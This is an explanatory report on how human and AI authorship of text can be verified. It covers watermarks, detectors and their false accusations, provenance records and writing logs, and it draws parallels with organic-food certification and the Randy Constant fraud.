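The watermark depends on places where Claude could use any of several words without much effect on the text. If Claude has written that Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*, only "Mathematica" can follow, so the key can't affect the choice of word. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than other prose. When Claude only proofreads a text, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

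According to Anthropic, a match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The lack of a match doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would have a different key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark may be undetectable in a short passage or after heavy editing. In December 2026 the company offered its detection tool only to certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities.

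Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could stamp them with an AI signature. The risk is small for light corrections but considerable for translation, because Claude chooses every word of a translation and so watermarks all of it. EU law treats translation as standard editing and exempts it from compulsory marking, but companies may still mark it. If an author wrote a report in Spanish and had Claude translate it, a watermark test would probably give the same result for the English version as for a report Claude had written from scratch.

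### How human writing dilutes a watermark

A simplified example shows why mixed texts are harder to test. Suppose unmarked words match the key 50% of the time and marked words match it 60% of the time. An unmarked text of 400 words should contain about 200 matches, with a standard deviation of 10. A fully marked text of the same length should contain about 240, which is four standard deviations higher. Fewer than one unmarked text in 30,000 would score that high by chance.

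In a mixed text, the unmarked words add chance variation without adding any signal. If *n* is the number of words and *s* is the marked share, the expected score in standard deviations is:

(0.1 × *s* × *n*) ÷ (0.5 × √*n*) = 0.2 × *s* × √*n*

To reach a score of four, a text therefore needs 400 ÷ *s*² words. Halving the marked share quadruples the length required.

| Marked share of the text | Words needed for four standard deviations |
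|---|---|
| 100% | 400 |
| 50% | 1,600 |
| 25% | 6,400 |
| 10% | 40,000 |

Suppose Claude was the model behind the example report. It was the last to work on 4,000 of the 10,000 words. If those words are fully marked, the report scores eight, which is very strong evidence that Claude was involved. But if the 1,000 words that nobody changed were the only AI text in the report, the score would be only two, which about one in 44 unmarked texts would exceed by chance. Testing those 1,000 words separately would raise the score to 6.3, but the tester would have to know where they were. Testing every passage in turn would make a false match more likely, so the tester would need a stricter cutoff.

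A high score also doesn't show how much of the text is marked. The example report should contain about 5,400 matches. A report with 8,000 marked words would contain the same number if its subject left the model less freedom, so that marked words matched only 55% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that this problem is unavoidable in one common type of watermark, in which each word either matches or doesn't. They also show that the marked share can be estimated in some schemes that give each word a graded score. SynthID-Text is not one of the three schemes they analyse, so it is unclear which result applies to Claude.

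Editing weakens a watermark faster than it replaces the model's words. Li and colleagues point out that one changed word can disturb several checks, because each check depends on the preceding words. If Claude's key uses four preceding words, one change can affect five checks. The 2,000 words that a model drafted and the author rewrote might therefore show little or no watermark, even if many of the model's phrases remained.

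### How detectors handle mixed text

Detectors don't need a key, and they work on text from any company's models. Most of the early ones sorted texts into "human" and "AI", so they are poorly suited to mixed work. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five AI models polish 300 human texts to different degrees, then ran 12 detectors on about 14,700 polished versions. When an older model, Llama 2, made only "extremely minor" changes, the detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts as AI, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Several detectors flagged heavily polished texts less often than lightly polished ones. Detectors were also less likely to notice edits by newer models, so two students who used AI in the same way, but with different models, could get different results.

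In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tried instead to measure the amount of AI editing. Three of the four authors are from Pangram Labs, which sells detectors. The team collected human texts written before large language models were widely available and had AI models edit them with instructions such as "Fix any mistakes". They measured how much each edited text differed from its original, and trained a detector to estimate that difference from the edited text alone. EditLens correctly classified new texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram's earlier detector.

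EditLens scores also vary sensibly with the kind of editing. Among nine commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, correcting mistakes produced the lowest scores, while summarising and adding detail produced the highest. When people edited AI text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases. But the detector performed worse on text from an AI model absent from its training data. One of the two distance measures also counts deletion as no change, so it would record no change if a model cut an author's report to a third of its length.

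A single score can also be the same for light editing throughout a text and heavy rewriting of a small part. If a model changes 80% of a report's words at a strength of 0.25, or 20% at a strength of 1, the overall score is 0.2 either way. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of words affected and the average strength of the changes separately. Reporting both figures would make the category "worked on by both" much more informative. But MixDetect estimates the share of words better than the strength of the changes. Given one edited word and one unedited word, it ranks the edited one higher about 88% of the time. This is useful for estimating a total but not accurate enough to settle who wrote a particular sentence.

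AI editing is hard to detect partly because it doesn't just leave weaker traces of the same kind as AI writing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and AI-generated ones. The AI-generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and a more even distribution of words than the human texts. The edited texts did not share this pattern, and measures of style distinguished them from AI-generated texts much better than from human texts.

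Texts that are about half AI may be especially hard to classify. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, made nine versions of each human document, with AI editing anywhere from none to all of the sentences. A Claude Haiku model classified sentences in student essays correctly 75% of the time at 40% AI editing, 63% at 50% and 70% at 60%. However, the 50% version was also the only one in which the AI editor was told to compress sentences, so the type of edit may explain the dip better than the share of AI editing does.

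### What the best detectors can do now

Detectors are now very good at recognising text written entirely by a model. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose AI models with the detector Pangram 4.1 on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts that were reliably human, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the authors works at Pangram, but outside evidence also suggests that Pangram rarely flags human text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text.

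The results for edited text are weaker, partly because of how AI prose is defined. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, the best performer in a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the prose as AI 81% of the time. The benchmark counted every such text as AI prose, including some versions in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. A detector therefore needs its own list of minimal operations, and its error rate depends partly on that list.

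Translation also complicates testing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. For an earlier version, Pangram reported slightly more false positives on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. A translated report could therefore carry Claude's watermark but fall outside a leading detector's scope.

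Desai and colleagues also tested whether AI models could identify who had supplied a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. In one part of the test, where people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. This weakens the objection that nobody can check a rule about ideas by reading the finished work. But on the same task, the specialised detector IdeaLens was right only 68% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. A model's outline for a report on flood defences may also be harder to recognise than a model's plot, because many competent people would organise the subject similarly.

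### False accusations

A label for mixed work depends most on a detector's "mixed" verdict, which seems to be much less reliable than its "AI" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. One of them, Pangram 3.1, wrongly classed at most 0.1% of these essays as "AI" in any year. The error rate was between 1.4% and 2.8% when "mixed" verdicts were also counted as errors.

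Such errors matter more when most of the people tested are honest. Suppose a labelling body tests 1,000 reports whose authors all claim to have written them unaided, and 900 are telling the truth. A detector that wrongly flags 2.8% of the honest authors and catches 80% of the others would flag 25 honest authors and 80 dishonest ones, so nearly a quarter of those flagged would be innocent. Counting only "AI" verdicts would reduce the 25 to about one, but many of the mixed reports would go undetected.

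The chance of a false accusation rises with the number of texts tested. Each applicant had written several essays, and in the worst year Pangram flagged at least one essay as "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 2.8%, an honest columnist who submits 20 columns has a 43% chance of being falsely accused at least once. Newer versions may do better. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and describes improvements on mixed text, but an overall rate doesn't show how often "mixed" is the wrong verdict.

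Some accusations are unfair even though the detector correctly identifies AI wording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model improved the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from the earlier period. The paper treats the flags as a risk to honest authors, but the model was free to do more than correct grammar, so a flag could be accurate about the wording. The flag leads to a false accusation when someone takes it to mean that the author didn't do the research or the thinking.

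Detectors are also least reliable against people who try to deceive them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-edited and AI-written abstracts after software designed to defeat detectors had reworked them. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 resists such attempts better than its predecessor, and the contest between detection and evasion will presumably continue, as it has with honey. For now, an author who openly uses a model to polish a text may be more likely to be accused than one who tries to hide it.

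Human judgement is a poor substitute for detection software. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers recognised AI essays better than chance but much less well than commercial detectors. In May 2026, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced an accusation of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The accusation did not hold up, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months too early in asking a model, because newer models give accurate verdicts and can quote the passages that support them. An author can dispute those reasons but still can't prove from the text alone that no model was involved.

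### Testing the example report

The table shows what the tests could probably establish about each part of the example report if the model was Claude, its output carried a watermark, and the tester could examine each part separately.

| Part of the report | Watermark test | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words: author only | No match beyond chance | Very probably "human" |
| 3,000 words: author drafted, model rewrote | Strong match | Probably "AI" or "AI-edited" |
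| 2,000 words: model drafted, author rewrote | Weak match or none | Uncertain |
| 1,000 words: model only | Strong match | Very probably "AI" |

The watermark would not distinguish the 3,000 words that began as the author's own draft from the 1,000 that Claude wrote alone. Neither test could show whether anyone had reviewed those 1,000 words.

Tests are much better at catching a seller who passes off a model's entire report as human work. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, testing the report would cost $5, while a false claim of human authorship could bring in an extra $2,500. A labelling body could afford to test every report it certifies. It could treat a flag as a reason to ask how the report was made, as food inspectors should with a suspicious jar of honey.

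## Records that follow a work from draft to publication

An author whose report has triggered a detector needs evidence of how they wrote it, which the finished text can't provide. In the example report, a copy saved before the model's rewrite could show that 3,000 words began as the author's own draft. Timber and cocoa companies have a similar problem, because certification doesn't change how wood or cocoa beans look. They solve it with a chain of custody, the records and handling rules that link a finished product to its inputs.

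### Five models for goods

*Chain of custody* (2020), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines five models that differ mainly in how much mixing they allow. The table adds a rough equivalent in writing for each.

| Model | Rule for goods | Equivalent for writing | What a reader can infer about one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Goods come from a single source and keep their certified characteristics throughout | A log traces every passage to whoever wrote it | Who wrote each passage |
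| Segregated | Certified goods from several sources may mix, but only with each other | Human and AI text stay in separate, labelled sections | Which sections are human |
| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified goods mix in a known proportion | Each text states its own human share | How much is human, but not which parts |
| Mass balance | They mix, and the proportion may hold only on average | A publisher reports one human share for everything it publishes | Very little |
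| Book and claim | The records need not be connected to the goods | A publisher buys credit for human writing done elsewhere | Nothing |

Adrian Henriques, who led work on the standard, ranks the models in this order of strength in an explainer for the British standards body BSI (2020). A supply chain that uses several models is described by the weakest of them. If eleven contributors to a book logged every passage and the twelfth reported only an average for the year's work, the editor could claim no more than an average for the book. This rule is stricter than the roll-up rule for cars and suits books better.

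ISO also warns companies not to use the standard on its own to support claims about a product, because a custody system doesn't specify the conditions of production. Similarly, a publisher that logged every keystroke would still need to define "human authored".

### Mass balance in a chocolate factory

In an invented example, a factory buys 1,000 tonnes of cocoa beans in a year, including 300 tonnes from certified farms, and tips them all into the same silos. Processing removes a fifth of the weight, leaving 800 tonnes of cocoa. The factory may then sell 240 tonnes (four fifths of 300) as certified.

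Those 240 tonnes are no different from the other 560. The mass-balance part of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) explains that nobody can tell which products came from which inputs. Someone who buys a certified bar can infer that the factory bought enough certified beans to cover the bars it sells as certified, as long as it counted no beans twice, but not that this bar contains any certified beans.

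This is defensible for cocoa, because a shopper who wants farmers to be treated better has helped pay for that, whichever bar the beans ended up in. But ISO acknowledges that companies apply the model in different ways, which may confuse consumers and make the model less credible.

### Averages and credits in publishing

Suppose a publisher issues ten reports of equal length a year, six written by people and four by a model. The mass-balance standard covers two accounting methods, one using a rolling average and the other using credits. With a rolling average, the publisher could print "60% human" on all ten reports, which would be false of every one. With credits, it could label any six reports "human", including the four that the model wrote.

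Either label would mislead readers of a single report, because they want to know who wrote the text in front of them. The overall share would help someone who wants to support publishers that employ human writers, but it belongs in the publisher's annual report rather than on a cover.

Book and claim would be worse. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) covers this model in a separate part, using renewable electricity as an example. Power from wind and coal mixes in the grid, so a customer buys a certificate that carries the exclusive right to claim a quantity of renewable power. Customers don't mind which power station supplies their electricity. But if a novelist wrote a book unaided and sold the credit to the publisher of an AI-written travel guide, the label "human authored" on the guide would be false. The novelist would also have to stop calling the novel human-written, having sold the right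 to make that claim.

A label for a single text therefore needs one of the first three models. The three-part label suggested earlier (40% person alone, 50% both, 10% model alone) is a form of controlled blending. Segregation would give readers more information, but it works only if the author keeps the parts in separate sections.

### Content Credentials

The most developed technical record comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and history, attached to the file or stored alongside it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how software can record each action on a file, when it happened, which program performed it and what type of source the material came from. A code computed from the file's contents ties the record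 to that file, and a digital signature reveals later tampering. A program that wrongly recorded AI text as human would still produce a valid signature, because signing doesn't check whether the record is accurate.

The source types come from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC (2024) has separate terms for media created using generative AI, media edited using it, and composites with at least one AI element. "Human-edited media" covers changes people make with non-generative tools. Another term covers automatic corrections, such as sharpening, that leave the main content alone, and is close to a list of minimal operations. But IPTC has retired its term for minor human edits, so correcting a comma and rewriting a chapter both count as "human-edited".

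Content Credentials list actions in order, so they can show that a model created a text and a person then changed it, which none of the EU's icons can do. Content Credentials can also apply to part of a file. One of C2PA's examples marks paragraphs three to five of a PDF, the executive summary, as AI-generated. The example report's author could mark its 1,000 unchanged words the same way, if the software allowed it. Marking passages is optional because many editing tools don't work with clearly defined regions.

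The model's outline fits C2PA's categories less well. One category covers material that people give an AI system, such as a prompt or a reference picture, but here the system produced the outline and a person used it. An optional field describes the level of human oversight, with values such as "prompt_guided". This field covers human involvement in generating the content, so it may not show whether anyone checked the facts afterwards.

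Anthropic's Claude attaches these credentials to supported files it generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check them with a free tool. Like the watermark, a credential shows only that Claude was involved, and Anthropic notes that Claude may have only converted the file.

### Writing logs, drafts and recordings

Other tools record the writing process. Grammarly's *About Authorship* describes a feature that tracks typing in Google Docs or Microsoft Word and, with the author's permission, reads the clipboard to identify where pasted text came from. The resulting report colours the text by source and gives the time spent on the document. It can also replay the whole process, including deletions. In an independent trial for Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship*, the tool correctly identified both typed and AI-generated text.

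Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) describes how an author could paste in AI text, run it through Grammarly's "Humanize" tool and get an Authorship report that classed it as "Typed by a Human". After the site complained, Grammarly moved such text to "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", under the heading "Copied from a Source". Spelling and grammar corrections still count as human typing. These categories are in effect a rule of origin, and the first version gave too much weight to the last edit.

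Saved drafts and chat histories are less tidy but cover more. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay, although an AI system proposed the thesis and restructured key paragraphs. A typing log would show an entirely human text. The paper introduces COTRACE, software that measures human and AI contributions from records of the collaboration. A tool like this could detect the influence of the example report's outline if the author had kept the conversation.

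De Cooman suggests that artists publish a time-lapse video of themselves at work. Viewers can watch a painting take shape, but De Cooman concedes that a video of a writer at a keyboard would prove nothing. Makers can also offer evidence when someone doubts their authorship. The Louvre bought a supposedly ancient gold tiara in 1896, and the goldsmith Israel Rouchomowsky later said that he had made it. When the museum's expert didn't believe him, he produced photographs from his studio and recreated small details without looking at the tiara. An author could explain on request why a paragraph is there and what it replaced, though someone who had studied a model's draft closely might manage this too.

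### Statements of who did what

Academic contribution statements list each person's roles in a project. They provide a vocabulary for describing what the logs contain, though they record nothing automatically. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes such a statement for AI-assisted work in information theory, the mathematics of communication. Authors would name the main components that AI helped develop and explain how those components fit into the result, without attributing every step of a proof.

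The proposal keeps origin and checking apart. If a model supplies a lemma (an intermediate result that a larger proof relies on) and the authors verify it, the lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution, but the proof as a whole can reach a verification level called A-1. A human proof that relies on an unchecked AI lemma can't reach that level. For the example report, a statement in this style might read:

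*A model proposed the outline. The author drafted 7,000 words, and a model rewrote 3,000 of them. A model drafted the other 3,000, and the author rewrote 2,000. The author has not checked the remaining 1,000.*

This is 36 words long and more informative than any percentage or icon. Few authors would volunteer the last sentence.

Memory is a poor basis for such a statement. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it, so authors should take notes as they work. Even good notes may not be enough to decide who deserves the credit. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), an image-editing study, looking through the history sometimes reminded participants of choices they had forgotten, but it didn't always change how they judged the contributions. *When No One Owns the Judgment* adds that a trace can't determine whether AI help was legitimate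 or whether it should reduce the author's professional credit.

### Records for the example report

Suppose the author wrote the report in Google Docs on one computer with Authorship switched on, pasted passages to and from a chatbot, and saved every draft and conversation. Suppose also that the PDF software could mark individual passages.

| Part of the report | Content Credentials | Authorship log | Saved drafts and chats |
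|---|---|---|---|
| Outline from a model | Probably missing | Only if the author pasted it into the document | Yes |
| 4,000 words: author only | Human-created | Typed by a human | Drafts only |
| 3,000 words: author drafted, model rewrote | Edited using AI | Copied from AI, with the author's draft in the replay | Both versions |
| 2,000 words: model drafted, author rewrote | Created using AI, then human-edited | Copied from AI and edited, or typed if the author started afresh | Both versions |
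| 1,000 words: model only | Created using AI | Copied from AI | Yes |
| Whether anyone checked those 1,000 words | Only if someone states it | No | Only if the author kept notes |

Saved drafts and chats are the most complete record, but also the easiest to leave gaps in. Review is hard to log because reading leaves few traces. The Authorship tool ends a writing session after ten minutes without activity, so an author who spent an hour checking the last 1,000 words against printed sources would appear to have been away from the desk.

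The log also has more ordinary gaps. If the author continued on a second computer, the earlier writing would show up as "Unknown", because Grammarly keeps each device's data separately. In Word, the history may become unreliable after 20 pages, and the example report would have 25 pages at 400 words a page. According to Plagiarism Today, text that Google's Gemini generates inside a Google Doc also counts as "Unknown", because nobody typed or pasted it. Honest authors will therefore have imperfect records, so an inspector can't treat every gap as a sign of cheating.

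### What happens to metadata after upload

Content Credentials are useful only if they reach the reader. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to click to see it in the description, and it didn't mention AI.

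Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested platforms' labels instead of the metadata behind them. In its first audit, in October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images and videos. Its second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 items and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

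Many of these failures occurred because platforms did not all read the same kinds of metadata, so one could display an accurate record that another missed. According to IPTC, Meta's image generator put the source type in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in Content Credentials. LinkedIn read only the credentials, and Instagram apparently read only the photo metadata. Pinterest read both but missed Google's credentials because they used a more complex format.

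The audits came before the AI Act's marking rules took effect in August, and platforms may have improved since. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July, as C2PA (2026) announced, but membership doesn't guarantee consistent labeling. Meta was already on the committee when Indicator found that Meta's AI website didn't seem to be adding credentials to images and videos. In May, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was concerned by reports that only some of the output from Meta's AI tools was properly labeled.

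An author who emails a PDF to a client avoids these platforms. But if a publisher copies the text into a web page, the marks on individual passages stay in the PDF. Converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can also strip the metadata, so anyone who wants to remove the record can easily do so.

### Retyped text and forged drafts

A writing log is also easy to get around. The author can use a phone to have a model write the report, then type it into a laptop, where the log will record human typing. At 50 words a minute, retyping 10,000 words takes three hours and 20 minutes. That costs $167 at the author's hourly rate, a third of what it would cost to rephrase the report, and the seller could then collect the extra $2,500 that clients pay for human work. Checking the timing of individual keystrokes doesn't help much, because a person is typing. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human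 Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes a stricter check, based on how the timing of each keystroke relates to the one before. The timing depends slightly on the previous keystroke when people compose, and less when they copy, so a cheat would have to simulate the composing pattern to pass.

Software can also imitate signs of genuine drafting that might otherwise expose the seller, such as the 40 hours spent on the example report and the false starts a real draft usually contains. Proctorio, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the problem, warns that AI tools can enter text gradually, with pauses and revisions, to create a believable version history. A seller could also finish a report, then ask a model for three rougher versions to present as early drafts.

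If the seller had to deposit a dated copy with an outsider every few days, they would have to plan any false history before finishing the report. That would make forgery more inconvenient but wouldn't prevent it. A log is more useful for defending an honest author against a mistaken accusation than for stopping a determined cheat.

### The loss of privacy

The most convincing records are also the most intrusive. Grammarly collects text that the author wrote and then deleted, the names of websites they copied from, and their prompts to AI systems. A shared report includes all of this unless the author leaves out the replay. A consultant's deleted paragraphs might contain a client's secrets, and a novelist may not want anyone to read the bad versions. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal data and says software should have the author's consent before embedding them in a file.

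Records attached to a file can also expose people who never use AI. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs production software that supports Content Credentials and enters her name, email address and country during setup. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. If the software has added her details to the file, sending it could reveal her identity.

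The obvious precaution is to publish less. The example report's author could print the 36-word statement in the report and keep the drafts, chats and replay private, showing them only in a dispute and only to an inspector who had promised confidentiality. Readers couldn't examine the evidence themselves, so they would have to rely on the inspector.

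## Certifiers, audits and fraud

People who buy organic food rely on inspectors to check how it was grown. Inspectors can't tell this from an ear of corn, so they examine the farm and its accounts. In the largest organic fraud in American history, inspectors visited for years without noticing anything wrong.

### How a certifier checks a farm

USDA writes the organic rules but leaves most farm inspections to certifiers it accredits, which may be private companies or public agencies. The certifiers also issue the certificates. There were 47,566 certified operations in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). USDA audits the certifiers and can suspend or revoke their accreditation.

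The federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification* require a farm seeking organic certification to submit a plan of how it will produce organic food. The certifier visits before approving the plan and at least once every calendar year afterwards. The farm must keep its records for five years and let the inspector see its non-organic land and buildings too.

On each visit the inspector checks that the farm follows its plan, looks for signs of banned substances, and traces products through the records. The inspector also does a mass-balance audit, the regulations' term for checking that the organic goods a business grew or bought account for those it sold, used or still holds. A farm with 500 organic acres that yield 120 bushels each can produce 60,000 bushels, so if it sold 90,000 as organic, at least 30,000 came from somewhere else. Despite its name, the audit doesn't permit the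 averaging that mass balance allows in a chocolate factory.

Surprise visits and laboratory tests reach far fewer farms. Certifiers must make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of their clients each year. FindLaw notes that they must also test samples from at least 5%, at their own expense. If a certifier chose its 5% at random every year, a farm would have about a 30% chance of an unannounced visit in seven years.

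Farms choose their certifiers and pay their fees, so a strict certifier risks losing business to a lenient one. Certifiers also have to pay for residue tests, which gives them another reason to do no more than the minimum. The regulations discourage farms from shopping around by requiring applicants to name any certifier they have already approached and hand over any notice of violations. But an applicant can avoid receiving a notice by withdrawing before the first certifier issues one.

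### How Randy Constant sold ordinary grain as organic

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, over 90% of it falsely marketed as organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa). The scheme involved at least $142 million in sales. In 2016, his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle, so other farmers sold meat as organic when it wasn't.

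Constant had certified organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, and he told customers that his grain came from them. In fact, some came from growers who didn't farm organically, some came from the certified fields after they had been sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and the rest was a mixture of organic and non-organic grain. An organic certificate applies to a farm or business, not a particular truckload, so he could sell all three under a genuine certificate.

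At least one application to certify land also contained a false statement. In 2015 an associate, Steven Whiteside, signed a form claiming that he owned or farmed certain fields and that nobody had used chemicals on them for three years. Constant co-signed the form as the applicant. Whiteside had no connection with the land, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, in *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*.

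Inspectors did not detect Constant's fraud. Maryann Kohl, a former inspector who knew him socially, believes she inspected his farms in 2007 or 2008. She saw no violations and said that if he was hiding something, he hid it very well (*Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history*, 2020, a *Kansas City Star* story republished by the Salina Post). Laboratory tests did not stop him either. In 2010, USDA's inspector general reviewed four certifiers responsible for 5,000 operations and found that none of them was testing for residues. A test would have worked only if the inspector had taken the sample before the chemicals washed away.

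A warning came in 2007, when a Nevada company made oil from a railcar of Constant's soybeans and one of its customers found that the beans were genetically modified, which organic rules forbid. The company's co-owner reported this to his certifier, the state of Nevada, but never heard back from USDA. Constant denied wrongdoing. According to the *Star*, he learned from the episode and never again tried to pass off genetically modified grain as organic. Honey adulterators adapted similarly when laboratories learned to detect maize syrup.

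A competitor exposed Constant after noticing that he was selling too much grain, too cheaply. Investigators found that he didn't have enough organic land to have grown it. The Cornucopia Institute, which monitors the organic industry, at first credited the discovery to a buyer's test for modified genes. The competitor's tip is better supported, because one of the prosecutors described it. Cornucopia's founder also told The Counter that the investigation happened only because others in the industry had reported Constant (*In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*, 2019).

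In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to ten years and two months in prison, and he died three days later. He had agreed to forfeit $128 million, but there were no assets left for his creditors to pursue. The certifier, Quality Assurance International, blamed his "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise" for misleading its inspectors. USDA was still auditing the company as an accredited certifier in 2025.

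Constant could hide his use of a chemical by waiting for rain, but anyone who compared his sales with the size of his land could detect the fraud. His rivals noticed the problem before his certifier did, even though they had less access to his records, perhaps because his low prices were costing them money.

### What changed in 2024

USDA responded with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which businesses have had to follow since 19 March 2024. USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) explains that importers and many brokers and traders now need certification of their own. Every organic shipment from abroad needs an electronic import certificate. At each annual inspection, certifiers must reconcile volumes and trace products back to the previous certified business. Certified businesses must also write fraud prevention plans.

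Brokers could make a supply chain impossible to follow. In another case, a South Dakota seller passed off $71 million of ordinary grain and oilseeds as organic. After USDA revoked the business's certificates, the people behind it continued through new brokerages, which didn't need certification at the time.

USDA argues that the new checks would have helped stop Constant earlier. This is plausible, since volume reconciliation targets the discrepancy that exposed him. But an inspector who sees only the seller's accounts can't find sales that are missing from them. If Constant had kept a second set of books, the inspector would have needed figures from his customers. The rule therefore also requires certifiers to share information. If ten feed mills each bought a believable amount from the same farm, only someone who added up all ten purchases would see that the farm couldn't have grown the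 total.

The results so far are mostly counts of enforcement activity. Tucker's *National Organic Program (NOP) Update* (2026) reports that USDA received 755 complaints in fiscal year 2025, resolved 700 cases and imposed more than $845,000 in civil penalties. That year USDA and customs officers diverted 12,000 tonnes of imports, worth about $7.7 million, to the conventional market. In the first half of 2026 they blocked another 417 tonnes, worth over $8.3 million, according to a USDA bulletin reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026).

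Individual cases show more clearly how the new paperwork can help find violations. USDA used import data to identify two companies that had brought in products from China without the required certificates and sold them as organic, according to its *Organic Insider*. One of them couldn't verify that its plant extracts and juices were organic, and the investigation led to the suspension of its supplier. Officers also stopped two shipments of pea protein at the port of Long Beach. One lacked a valid import certificate. The other tested positive for a prohibited substance, which documents alone might not have revealed.

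None of this shows whether fraud has fallen, because nobody knows how much there is. The United States imported $828 million of organic beef from Australia and Uruguay alone in 2025, so the blocked goods were a tiny share of the trade. That could mean fraud is rare or most of it gets through. About 95% of import certificates matched customs filings in 2025, but a match shows only that the two documents agree. Tucker also lists the quality of certifiers' volume and traceability exercises among the remaining problems. The Cornucopia Institute, in *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026), adds that low staffing at the organic programme may affect enforcement in the longer term.

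### How human-authorship marks are enforced

The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark has none of these checks. Authors certify their own books by signing a licence agreement in which they promise that the text meets the Guild's standard, and nobody inspects the manuscript. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

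The Authors Guild checks who is signing. Non-members must prove their identity to an outside company and pay $10 for each title, while members have already gone through a check and pay nothing. An author can register only ten titles a year without special permission. Each title gets its own number, which anyone can look up in a public database.

These measures work best against people who publish AI books in bulk. Someone uploading hundreds of titles a year would soon reach the limit and need more real identities to get around it. The measures do much less to stop a novelist who has a model write one book a year. The identity check still helps in such cases, because the Guild knows whom to sue and can refuse that person's next application. The Authenticity Initiative, a rival scheme that charges $50 a year for a seal, threatens to ban the offender's pen name, which an author could easily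 replace.

An author who lies to the Guild breaks its licence, infringes its trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild says offenders may have to pay significant damages. It can also make them tell distributors and customers that the book didn't qualify, according to *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a blog post by Writer Beware, which warns writers about scams and bad deals.

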